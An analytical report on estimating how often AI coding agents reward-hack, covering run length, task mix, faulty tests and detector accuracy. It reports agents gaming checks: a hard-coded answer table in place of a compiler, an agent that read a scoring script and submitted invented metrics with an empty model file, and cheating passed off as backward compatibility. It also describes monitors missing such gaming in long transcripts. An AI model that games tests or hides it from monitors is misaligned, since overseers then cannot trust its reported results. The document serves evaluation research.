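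Programming language also changes with size in this set. Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines use Python, while all the tasks of 25,000 lines or more use C or Go. Some of the trend could therefore arise because agents make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

The gap can't yield a hazard because it measures severity, not the chance of an event. Suppose one agent passes every visible test in ten runs and fails a tenth of the hidden tests each time. Another also passes every visible test in ten runs, but fails every hidden test in one run and none in the rest. Both have an average gap of 10 points. If all these failures came from gaming, the first agent gamed all ten runs and the second gamed one.

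Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues classified by hand. In the clearest case, Codex had to write a C compiler but produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the version with the better visible score, so both the model and the selection rule contributed to the result.

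More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately reward hacking, but its 65-point gap still counts in full.

They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision for a different test suite. Its gap was 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but the model had never worked on the benchmark, and ordinary incomplete testing explains the gap better. Larger programs have more places for such errors, so the gap could grow with size even if every agent worked honestly.

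One experiment gave agents visible tests that combined features, as the hidden tests do. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agents could do the work when the tests required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. If the agents had simply been ignoring the hidden requirements, more information about them should not have widened the gap, so inability is the more likely cause there.

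### More work on the same task

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, comes closer to a proper test because it follows the same tasks as the agent keeps working. Agents spent 100 rounds trying to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. In the study, a result counts as reward hacking if the program runs faster by itself but doesn't speed up the training of a full model that uses it.

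The share of such results rose from 26.4% after ten rounds to 57.8% after 100, whereas a constant hazard would predict 95%. The tenfold increase in length raised the cumulative hazard less than threefold, which gives a coefficient of 0.45. Elsewhere, the appendix gives an average of 78.5% for the standard agents over 100 rounds, but even that figure would raise the coefficient only to 0.70.

These numbers describe the state of the work after a given round, not the first gaming event. An agent that exploits the benchmark in round 20 and finds a real improvement in round 60 no longer counts as gaming in round 100, which lowers the coefficient. The measure also includes honest optimizations that do not help in training. The numbers are still reasonable evidence against simple proportionality, since a few late improvements would have to remove a great many hacked results to turn 95% into 57.8%.

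Developers can also lengthen a run by letting the model reason more before it acts. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) raised the reasoning budget of Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens, and switched OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro from low to high effort. Three of their eight settings are coding tasks, and two of those include a test that requires a wrong answer.

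All six models gamed more often with the larger reasoning budget, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. If gaming were proportional to reasoning tokens, an agent with a 30% rate at the small budget would have a 90% rate at the large one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the effect as weakly positive. Two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. However, models may not use their whole budget, and more thought about a decision isn't the same as more opportunities to cheat. The result is a reason not to use reasoning tokens as the measure of exposure, but it provides little evidence about longer projects.

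### When agents can game only some tasks

The low coefficient in the graphics experiment could also arise because agents can game some of the tasks but not others. If so, a projection to long runs would be much lower.

Suppose 5% of one-hour runs contain gaming. If every task has the same constant hazard, 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, of 40-hour runs will contain gaming. But if only a tenth of the tasks have an exploitable weakness, agents gamed half of the one-hour runs at those tasks, which implies a hazard of 0.69 per hour. Almost every 40-hour run at those tasks will then contain gaming, and no run at the other tasks will, so the overall rate will be about 10%.

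| Share of tasks that agents can game | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 9.8% | 34% | 87% |
| Half | 5% | 9.5% | 28% | 49% |
| A tenth | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |

The one-hour rate can't show which row is correct, and slightly longer runs help little. Even an evaluator who knew the 5% exactly would need about 1,300 two-hour runs, each on a different task, to have an 80% chance of telling the first row from the last. With eight-hour runs, about 25 would be enough. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend some of it on a few runs that are much longer than the rest.

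The last row assumes that longer projects have the same share of exploitable tasks. A large project may have more test files and scoring scripts, and therefore more weaknesses, which would raise the ceiling above 10%. Some agents could also exceed 87%, because the hazard could rise during a run. The models that rarely gamed Thaman's standard tasks gamed the hard ones more often than a constant hazard would predict.

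### What the study of failures adds

Researchers have studied this question in more detail for failure than for gaming. An agent can fail at any task but can game only a task that has a weakness, so differences between tasks probably matter more for gaming. A model's good fit to failures is therefore weak evidence that it fits gaming. METR's standard method also counts cheating runs as failures, so its failure data already contain some gaming.

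In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord argued that a constant hazard fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. Under his model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The model also predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

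Other models fit less well. Kwa and colleagues found that the length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%, while a constant hazard would make it 3.1 times shorter. Those ratios correspond to coefficients between about 0.6 and 0.8. Ord also noticed that people did better on long tasks than his model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

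In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that the hazard is constant. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall, to METR's data and found a coefficient significantly below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6 for agents, and the value for people was 0.37. At 0.6, doubling a task's length raises the cumulative hazard by about half.

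*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), by contrast, points towards a constant hazard. It used 10,664 runs to compare three shapes for the fall in success with length, across 36 combinations of model and task. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The comparison did not include a gradually falling hazard, though, so a hazard with a coefficient of 0.8 could easily have been mistaken for a constant one.

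The main objection to Ord's later conclusion is that a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same low coefficients, as he noted in a footnote to his first paper. Ruiqi Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding in both of two separate runs equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. This still holds when averaging over easy and hard tasks, if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

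Zhao takes the share of tasks on which two runs both succeed, then uses the ordinary success curve to find how much longer a task would have to be for a single run to succeed at the same rate. If the task would have to be exactly twice as long, the hazard is constant. If it would have to be more than twice as long, the hazard falls during a task, and if less than twice, the hazard rises.

None of METR's models gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising one. In the newer data, this finding disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed. The method also measures length in human time, so an apparent rise could just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

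An evaluator could use the same reasoning to project the gaming rate of long runs from short ones. If each task has its own constant hazard, a run n times as long has the same chance of containing no gaming as n short runs at that task. The projected rate is the share of tasks where at least one of n short runs contained gaming. In the example where agents can game a tenth of the tasks, two one-hour runs per task would give 7.5% and 40 would give 10%, which are the correct rates for two-hour and 40-hour runs.

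In *SWE-Marathon*, 15 of the 20 tasks had at least one gaming attempt in 65 runs of each task. Projecting from this, 75% of runs 65 times as long would include a gaming attempt, whereas pooling all the runs and applying the constant-hazard formula gives more than 99.9%. The calculation treats the benchmark's nine models as one agent and assumes that a longer project only adds more of the same work. With 20 tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the 75% estimate is 51% to 91%.

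## Differences between task sets

METR's June 2025 post on reward hacking reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, METR's set of seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, it gamed at least 30% of its runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate. RE-Bench problems are longer than most HCAST tasks, so length could in principle explain the difference.

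### How much of the gap length explains

If the hazard of reward hacking is constant, −ln(1 − p) grows in proportion to run length, where p is the share of runs with reward hacking. This value is 0.0070 for HCAST's rate of 0.7% and 0.358 for RE-Bench's rate of 30.1%. For length alone to explain the difference, RE-Bench runs would have to be 51 times as long as HCAST runs. If each RE-Bench problem takes a human eight hours, HCAST tasks would have to average a little over nine minutes.

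They are almost certainly longer than that. The 97 HCAST tasks that Kwa and colleagues used take people between one minute and 30 hours, and a single 30-hour task adds nearly 19 minutes to the average. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the full collection has 189 tasks in 78 families, and that tasks in the 11 families METR has released take 1 to 450 minutes.

Estimating the average requires assuming how the tasks are spread over these ranges. The estimates in the table are based on an even spread on a logarithmic scale, with as many tasks between one and ten minutes as between ten and 100 minutes.

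| Assumed range of HCAST tasks | Average length | RE-Bench rate predicted from length | Factor left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 450 minutes | 74 minutes | 4.5% | 8 |
| 1 minute to 30 hours | 240 minutes | 1.4% | 25 |

Adjusting for task length would raise the 0.7% rate to between 1.4% and 4.5%, but o3's cumulative hazard on RE-Bench would still be 8 to 25 times higher than expected. Errors in the human times probably can't explain this excess, because ErnestScribbler's largest systematic error was a factor of 2.3, which would still leave more than a threefold difference.

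The agent's own running time is harder to rule out. According to *Think Fast*, most HCAST tasks are scored as either right or wrong, so an agent can stop once it has an answer. An agent trying to make a program faster can continue until its budget runs out. The RE-Bench runs may therefore have taken more steps, relative to the HCAST runs, than the human times suggest.

The differences within RE-Bench are better evidence against length as the explanation. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that METR found gaming in 100% of runs on certain RE-Bench tasks. If o3 always gamed one of the seven problems and METR ran them all equally often, the average gaming rate on the other six would be about 18%. If it always gamed two, the average on the other five would be about 2%. All seven have the same rated length, so something else must explain the differences in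 their rates.

METR's main explanation is that agents can read the scoring code in RE-Bench tasks. It also mentions differences in difficulty and in the scaffold as possible causes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited this kind of access in a task from Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, where it had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions, which looked for three performance figures and a model file but never loaded the model. The agent then made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty file.

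The explanation affects any projection from the RE-Bench rate. If the hazard is constant, a cumulative hazard of 0.358 over eight human hours is 0.045 per hour, which predicts gaming in 4.4% of one-hour tasks. If o3 instead games whenever it finds an exploitable scorer at the start, it would game about 30% of one-hour tasks with the same weaknesses. The predictions differ by a factor of about seven, and the published rates aren't enough to determine which is right.

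### The pooled rate follows the task mix

An evaluator who pools the two collections can get almost any rate between 0.7% and 30.1%, depending on what share of the runs come from RE-Bench. If a tenth do, the pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 30.1%, or 3.6%. If half do, it is 15.4%. A reader who saw these two figures a year apart might conclude that reward hacking had more than quadrupled, even if the agent had not changed.

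The mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. In Thaman's results, o3 has a lower gaming rate than DeepSeek-R1-Zero in each of the benchmark's four task families. But o3 would have looked worse if one evaluator had tested it only on speeding up programs, where its rate is 14.5%, and another had tested DeepSeek-R1-Zero only on building data pipelines, where its rate is 12.1%.

Comparing models on the same tasks avoids this problem. Gray Swan tests models on 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every model ran every scenario equally often, the task mix explains none of that spread. It could still explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's rates on Gray Swan's scenarios and on CheatBench.

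### Direct standardization

Epidemiologists compare death rates in countries with different age structures by calculating a rate for each age group and then averaging these rates with the same weights for every country. This is direct standardization. For gaming, the groups are kinds of task, and the standardized hazard is

h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …,

where h₁ is the hazard for the first kind of task, w₁ is the share of working hours that it makes up in a chosen reference mix, and the weights add up to one.

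Suppose evaluator A tests model X and evaluator B tests model Y. Both record 1,000 hours of work, counting each run only up to its first gaming event, but A mostly uses tasks that hide the scorer.

| | Hours | Gamed runs | Hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, hidden scorer | 900 | 9 | 0.010 |
| Model X, readable scorer | 100 | 20 | 0.200 |
| Model X, all tasks | 1,000 | 29 | 0.029 |
| Model Y, hidden scorer | 400 | 2 | 0.005 |
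| Model Y, readable scorer | 600 | 60 | 0.100 |
| Model Y, all tasks | 1,000 | 62 | 0.062 |

Y's hazard is half of X's on each kind of task, even though its pooled hazard is more than twice as high. Weighting the kinds of task equally gives standardized hazards of 0.105 for X and 0.053 for Y. Weighting them for a company whose agents can read the scorer during a fifth of their working hours gives 0.048 and 0.024.

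The choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking here, because Y is better on both kinds of task. The weights would matter for a third model with hazards of 0.002 with a hidden scorer and 0.15 with a readable one, which would beat Y only if agents could read the scorer less than about 6% of the time. Publishing the separate hazards lets readers apply their own weights.

Standardization also gives small groups more influence. X's hazard with a readable scorer is estimated from only 100 hours, but it gets half the weight in the first comparison. The standard error of X's standardized hazard is 0.022, compared with 0.007 for Y, and nearly all of it comes from those 100 hours.

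The standardized hazard can be projected to longer work if an agent keeps moving between tasks with readable scorers and tasks with hidden ones. At 0.048 per hour, X would game at least once in 62% of 20-hour runs. If each 20-hour project is entirely of one kind, the company should project each kind separately and average the results. If a fifth of the projects have readable scorers, X would game 98% of those and 18% of the rest, or 34% overall.

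### When standardization fails

An evaluator with no runs on a certain kind of task has no hazard for that kind to put into the average. The rule of three can't set an upper limit either, because it would divide three by zero hours. Even ten hours without reward hacking give an upper limit of 0.3 per hour, which is too high to be useful. The two evaluators can compare the kinds of task they share, but the result applies only to those kinds. Discarding gamed runs can leave an evaluator with no runs on some kinds of task, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's long tasks.

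Two evaluators' tasks can also share a label but differ in a way nobody recorded. Evaluator A's readable scorers might have integrity checks that stop most exploits, while B's have none. The calculation would then attribute the effect of the checks to the models. More data wouldn't fix this, because the error is in how the evaluators defined the groups.

Fixed weights can become outdated as models improve. *EvilGenie* found that newer Anthropic reasoning models gamed its programming problems less often than older ones. It points out that the newer models also solved more of the problems, so they may now game harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain. A standardized rate based on the old mix of tasks would also fall, even if the models still gamed harder ones.

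### Faulty tests

In nine of *EvilGenie*'s 154 problems, the tests reject some correct solutions. Some of the nine allow several valid answers but have tests that accept only one, and others have test cases that break the rules of the problem. In one problem, the expected answer is an arbitrary choice among the valid ones, so an agent can hardly pass without copying that answer or changing the tests.

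Codex hard-coded answers on one of the 145 sound problems (0.7%) and four of the nine faulty ones (44%). Claude Code did so on three of each, and Gemini CLI on none of the sound problems and two of the faulty ones. All the problems come from the same difficulty category of the same collection, so task length is unlikely to explain the difference. Under a constant hazard, Codex's runs on the faulty problems would have to be about 85 times as long as its runs on the sound ones to produce this increase.

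That factor is very imprecise, because the exact 95% confidence interval for four out of nine is 14% to 79%. The selection of problems may also have inflated the rate. *EvilGenie* used GPT-5 to identify seven of the faulty problems and added the other two after people had reviewed the agents' runs. If Codex gamed both of those two, removing them would lower its rate to two out of seven, or 29%, still far above 0.7%.

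The faulty problems are 6% of the set but account for four of Codex's five hard-coded submissions. Without them, Codex's rate falls from 3.2% to 0.7%. Faulty problems can also change which model has the highest rate. When *EvilGenie* ran models in a common scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had by far the highest rate on sound problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than Claude on the faulty ones.

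Other benchmarks probably contain more faulty tests than their users realize. Buntz reports that OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. The share in the whole benchmark may be lower, since auditors tend to start with suspicious problems. An evaluator who finds faulty tasks should usually remove them or report them separately. It is debatable whether an agent that copies an arbitrary expected answer has gamed the task, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges that its labels are uncertain in such cases.

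### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic has repeated its test on impossible coding tasks with models newer than Claude Opus 4.5, again using both an ordinary prompt and one that discourages hacking. The technology site All Things How gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the results for the somewhat older Claude Mythos Preview. Both also cover Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 do not list this test in their tables of contents.

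| Model, newest first | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

These rates are conditional on there being no honest solution, so they don't carry over to ordinary work. To estimate an overall rate, a reader needs the share of impossible tasks, s, as well as the rate r on those tasks and the rate r₀ on all others:

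overall rate = s × r + (1 − s) × r₀.

If 2% of a company's tasks are impossible, they add 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate for Opus 4.7 with the ordinary prompt and 0.25 points with the other prompt. Most companies don't know their value of s. They may also have tasks that are possible but beyond the agent's ability, and it is unclear whether an agent treats these the same way as impossible tasks.

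All six percentages are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 runs per figure, or a multiple of 40. With 40 runs, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three runs and could easily be chance. With the prompt against hacking, Opus 4.7 would have hacked in 5 runs and Opus 4.6 in 15, a difference that would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. The two models therefore probably respond differently to the prompt, even though they hack equally often without it.

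The kind of work also matters. *Reward Hacking* also reports results for impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of these with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with the prompt against hacking. With the same change of prompt, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. The increase may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a prompt that reduces hacking in coding will do so elsewhere.

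### The environment

Thaman measured the effect of the environment by running the same tasks with tighter security. In the original version, the agent could read the grading scripts and other files that could give away answers. Thaman argues that this reflects common practice, since SWE-bench also puts its test files in the agent's workspace. The hardened version restricted file access, protected the paths that affect scoring, randomized intermediate results, and checked each step and the format of the output more strictly.

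The gaming rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the hazard were constant, runs would have to be about eight times shorter to produce the same drop. Stricter scoring boundaries alone cut the gaming rate by 41.5%, and restricted file access alone cut it by 36.9%.

Hardening removes opportunities to cheat, so the 0.8% doesn't mean that the models had become more honest. For example, o3 solved the request-ID task honestly once it could no longer reach the file with the answers. An agent that looks for an answer file and finds nothing may also leave no event for the rules to count. A company that puts o3 in an unprotected environment should expect a rate closer to the higher one.

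The subject of the task made less difference than the degree of protection. Most of the models that gamed regularly did so about twice as often when speeding up programs as when building data pipelines. If an evaluator can record only one feature, the degree of protection is therefore more useful.

### The wording of the prompt

METR also tested whether changing the prompt would stop o3 from gaming. Under one of the several versions it tried, o3 still gamed 14 of 20 runs. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 46% to 88%, so a sample of 20 runs can reveal only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50%, an evaluator would need about 93 runs with each prompt.

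Opus 4.7's rate dropped from 45% to 12.5%, so a prompt can have a large effect on a newer model. The drop is a 4.5-fold reduction in cumulative hazard, compared with 1.3-fold for Opus 4.6, so a single correction factor for the prompt would be wrong for at least one of them.

Evaluators sometimes encourage gaming instead. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* presents test scenarios from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, including one adapted from METR's RE-Bench. The prompts range from "Please win at all costs" to "Please don't cheat". A rate pooled across these prompts would depend on how many runs used each wording, just as a rate pooled across HCAST and RE-Bench depends on how many runs came from each.

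### How many categories to use

Runs can be split by whether the tests are sound, whether an honest solution exists, whether the agent can read the scorer, whether the environment is hardened, and whether the prompt forbids gaming. These five conditions give 32 combinations, many of which would be empty in a benchmark with 20 tasks. Removing tasks with unsound tests and reporting tasks with no honest solution separately leaves eight combinations, which is more realistic for a large evaluation.

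A regression needs less data to include all the features because it estimates one effect per feature instead of one hazard per combination of features. The simplest version assumes that each feature multiplies every model's hazard by the same amount. *EvilGenie*'s results for faulty tests and Anthropic's results for prompts contradict that assumption, so the regression must estimate the effects of at least those two features separately for each model. An evaluator with only a few gaming events can't do that.

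## Gaming that detectors miss and false alarms

On RE-Bench, METR inspected o3's runs with abnormally high scores, then read every run in the three task families where that inspection had found gaming. HCAST scores cannot exceed 1, so a high score there is little evidence of gaming. Instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet screened the HCAST runs and people reviewed the ones it flagged. Part of the 43-fold gap between o3's rates on RE-Bench and HCAST may therefore come from the difference in detection methods.

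Missed gaming probably explains only a small part of the gap. In a separate comparison using another model's runs, the screening found two of the three cases that high scores had revealed. If it also found two thirds of the gaming on HCAST, o3's true rate there was 1.05% instead of 0.7%, and the gap shrinks to 29-fold. To explain the whole gap, the screening would need to have missed about 98% of the gaming on HCAST.

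### What each method can see

Held-out tests examine only the submitted program. They take few resources to run, and the agent's comments and explanations can't affect the result. *EvilGenie* flags submissions that pass every visible test but fail a hidden one. This rule catches only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 33 hard-coded or heuristic submissions on the sound problems. Most of the others failed a visible test, but three heuristic solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests. The rule also raises false alarms. Of the 14 submissions it flagged from the three commercial agents, four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or mishandled an unusual input.

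A file-edit check detects only changes to the test files, so it would have missed all the hard-coding by Codex and Claude Code, which didn't touch those files. All but one of its alarms in *EvilGenie* came from Gemini tidying up.

Searching for unusually high scores catches only successful gaming. Many of o3's attempts to game RE-Bench failed, so METR found far more cases once people had read all the runs in the affected task families. A clever but legitimate solution can also score unusually high, so someone has to check whether a high score came from gaming.

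An LLM judge can catch failed attempts if it reads the whole transcript. The judges in *EvilGenie* see only the final program, which is short, and they do well on it. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But people reviewed only 27 submissions, nearly all because a detector had flagged them, and spot-checked some of the rest, so gaming that every detector missed would mostly count as honest.

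Some gaming may be impossible to recognize from a transcript, because whether an action counts as gaming can depend on facts outside it, such as whether the scorer ever used the file that the agent changed. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the transcript and the result, but no records from the computer that ran the scorer. The model missed 65% of the gamed runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which is less accurate than tossing a coin. The percentages suggest a small sample, 40 runs of each kind, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a poor result.

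Reading an agent's reasoning helps detect gaming when the agent explains its plan. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models that expose their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that automated monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning. Copying an answer from a file takes little reasoning, so it may be among the harder exploits to catch this way.

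In *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges, the reasoning mattered less than the rest of the transcript. The benchmark measures how often a judge gives a gamed response a higher suspicion score than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.977 with the full transcript, 0.950 without the reasoning, and 0.645 with only the reasoning.

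Human review is usually the standard for judging the other methods, but reviewers also make mistakes. METR found gaming easy to recognize when the agent described its strategy. Otherwise, METR had to be familiar with the task and read the code carefully. Some cases are ambiguous. In one task, o3 often tried to read contest answers as if they were available, though they were not. METR counted this as gaming, but another evaluator could reasonably have called it a mistake.

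### Correcting a flagged share

A detector's sensitivity is the share of gamed runs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. The flagged share of all runs combines the two:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

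If a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 11% of runs, the true rate of gaming is (0.11 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 8%. The formula works only if the judge flags gamed runs more often than honest ones. *BenchShield*'s model flags honest runs more often, so more gaming would produce fewer flags.

The equation also puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs on its private coding tasks, so its false-positive rate on that model's honest code must be close to zero. The 14% it flagged for Claude Sonnet 4 therefore probably includes few false alarms, unless the classifier is more likely to flag Sonnet's honest code than Opus's. *EvilGenie* points out that Anthropic published no validation data for the classifier, so outsiders can't tell how much gaming it misses.

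People who review the flags remove the false alarms but can't restore the missed cases. The correction for a reviewed count is then simpler:

true rate = confirmed share / sensitivity.

Before correcting a published rate, a reader has to know whether it counts flags or confirmed cases.

### METR's count for GPT-5

*EvilGenie* reports that METR found gaming in 18 of GPT-5's 789 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench, or 2.3%. It also reports that METR's judge had a false-positive rate of 4.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.7%.

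The 2.3% rate, or 18 runs, is almost certainly based on cases that people had confirmed, although *EvilGenie* doesn't mention human review. The 18 can't be the number of runs the judge flagged, because at a false-positive rate of 4.6% it would have flagged about 35 honest runs even if it had caught no gaming. If the 18 were the judge's flags, the formula would also give an impossible true rate of about −3%.

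If 2.3% is the true rate, the judge should have produced roughly these results:

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Honest | 771 | 35 | 736 |
| All | 789 | 50 | 739 |

The judge flags about 6.4% of runs, and only about 30% of its flags are correct. A publisher who reported the flags without reviewing them would overstate the rate nearly threefold. Unreviewed flags from a better judge would also overstate it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest false-positive rate in the tests by Quan and colleagues, at 2.2%. Its accuracy implies a sensitivity of about 89% if half the responses were gamed. At a true rate of 2.3%, about half of its flags would be false.

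The formula can recover 2.3% from the 6.4%, but the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate is 4% instead of 4.6%, the corrected figure is 3.0%, and if it is 5%, the corrected figure is 1.8%. Correcting a low gaming rate without reviewing the flags therefore takes thousands of honest runs to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough.

The 18 cases may also leave out some gaming. If the judge flagged all 18, dividing by its sensitivity gives an estimate of 21.6 cases, or 2.7% of runs. But the judge's 16.7% miss rate matches three out of 18, so METR may have found three cases that the judge missed and already included them in the 18. The true rate would then be 2.3%, unless there were other cases that no method detected.

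In METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a judge based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them as reward hacks, or 3.6% of all runs. The other 13 flags imply a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. The judge had caught 95% of known hacks by other models, and dividing the confirmed rate by that sensitivity gives an estimated hacking rate of 3.8%.

That correction may be too small. Known hacks are probably easier to detect than the rest, because somebody has already found them. They also came from other models, and Codex-Max may game its tasks in less obvious ways. If the judge caught only half of its gaming, the true rate was 7.3%.

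A monitor's sensitivity can also fall from one model to the next. METR warns that developers who penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming may teach it to game in ways the monitor can't detect. The reported rate would then fall faster than the true rate, and a correction that uses the old sensitivity would underestimate the true rate.

### Estimating missed cases from two methods

An evaluator without a set of known hacks can estimate the number of hacks by comparing the results of two detection methods on the same runs. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

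METR applied its high-score check and its LLM monitor to RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The high-score check found three cases and the monitor found four. Two cases were in both groups, so the methods found five different cases between them. The monitor caught two of the three cases found by the other method, which suggests a sensitivity of two thirds. If its four cases are two thirds of the total, the total is

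3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

By this estimate, there is one case that neither method caught. The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that the monitor is just as likely to catch a case whether or not the high-score check finds it. That is doubtful here, because the high-score check can find only gaming that succeeded, and successful gaming may be more blatant than a failed attempt that the agent abandoned. If the monitor also catches blatant cases more easily, the methods overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate of six is too low. An estimate can be too high if each method tends to find what the other misses.

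The counts are also very small. The estimate would be 12 if one case were shared instead of two, and 4 if three were shared. Even if the runs contained 20 real cases, two independent methods that found three and four of them would share at least two about 9% of the time. Five cases can support little more than METR's own conclusion that its counts may be a significant underestimate.

### False alarms that look like a hazard

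Detection errors affect length-adjusted rates most when they vary with run length. Suppose every agent is honest, but a judge raises a false alarm at 0.1% of steps. It will flag 1 − 0.999^50, or 5%, of 50-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. Real gaming at a constant hazard of 0.1% per step would produce the same shares. A regression of the flagged share on length would give a coefficient of exactly 1, and the analyst would conclude that gaming rises in proportion to length.

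More data would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain. To find the error, someone has to review the flags or run the judge on long runs that people have already found honest. Reviewing the flags also takes more work as runs get longer, since reviewers would have to read nearly two thirds of the 1,000-step runs.

A judge that gives one verdict on the whole transcript won't necessarily raise more false alarms on longer runs, because it doesn't decide separately at each step. The risk is greater when evaluators divide a long transcript into parts and judge each one. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of honest parts and its errors are independent, it will flag 22% of honest runs that have eight parts. Dividing every run into eight parts at least gives short and long runs the same number of chances for a false alarm. If the parts have a fixed size instead, a run ten times as long has ten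 times as many chances.

Missed cases distort the results in the opposite direction. If a detector's sensitivity falls as transcripts get longer, a constant hazard appears to fall, and this alone can produce a regression coefficient below 1. Human review removes false alarms but does not recover missed cases, so reviewed counts will tend to understate gaming in long runs.

### How accurate judges are on long runs

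The most direct evidence that sensitivity falls with length is Martin and Roger's finding, in *Classifier Context Rot*, that leading models used as classifiers miss dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts. They also note that transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely include any above 100,000. Not all the dangerous actions they studied are reward hacking, but a judge has to find reward hacking in the same kind of transcript.

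The clearest comparison for gaming itself is between codebases of different sizes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions. In one problem, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so they count any run that passes as cheating. They can therefore label runs without interpreting transcripts.

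Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 then judged the transcripts of passing runs. Of these, 193 came from LiveCodeBench, whose problems need a single file of code, and 2,371 came from SWE-bench, where agents repair real software that spans many files.

| Judge | Cheating caught, single-file problems | Cheating caught, multi-file problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86–89% | 42–50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86–89% | 57–65% |

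Some agents whose gaming went undetected had justified their changes. In one case, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the outdated setting priority and said this was for backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

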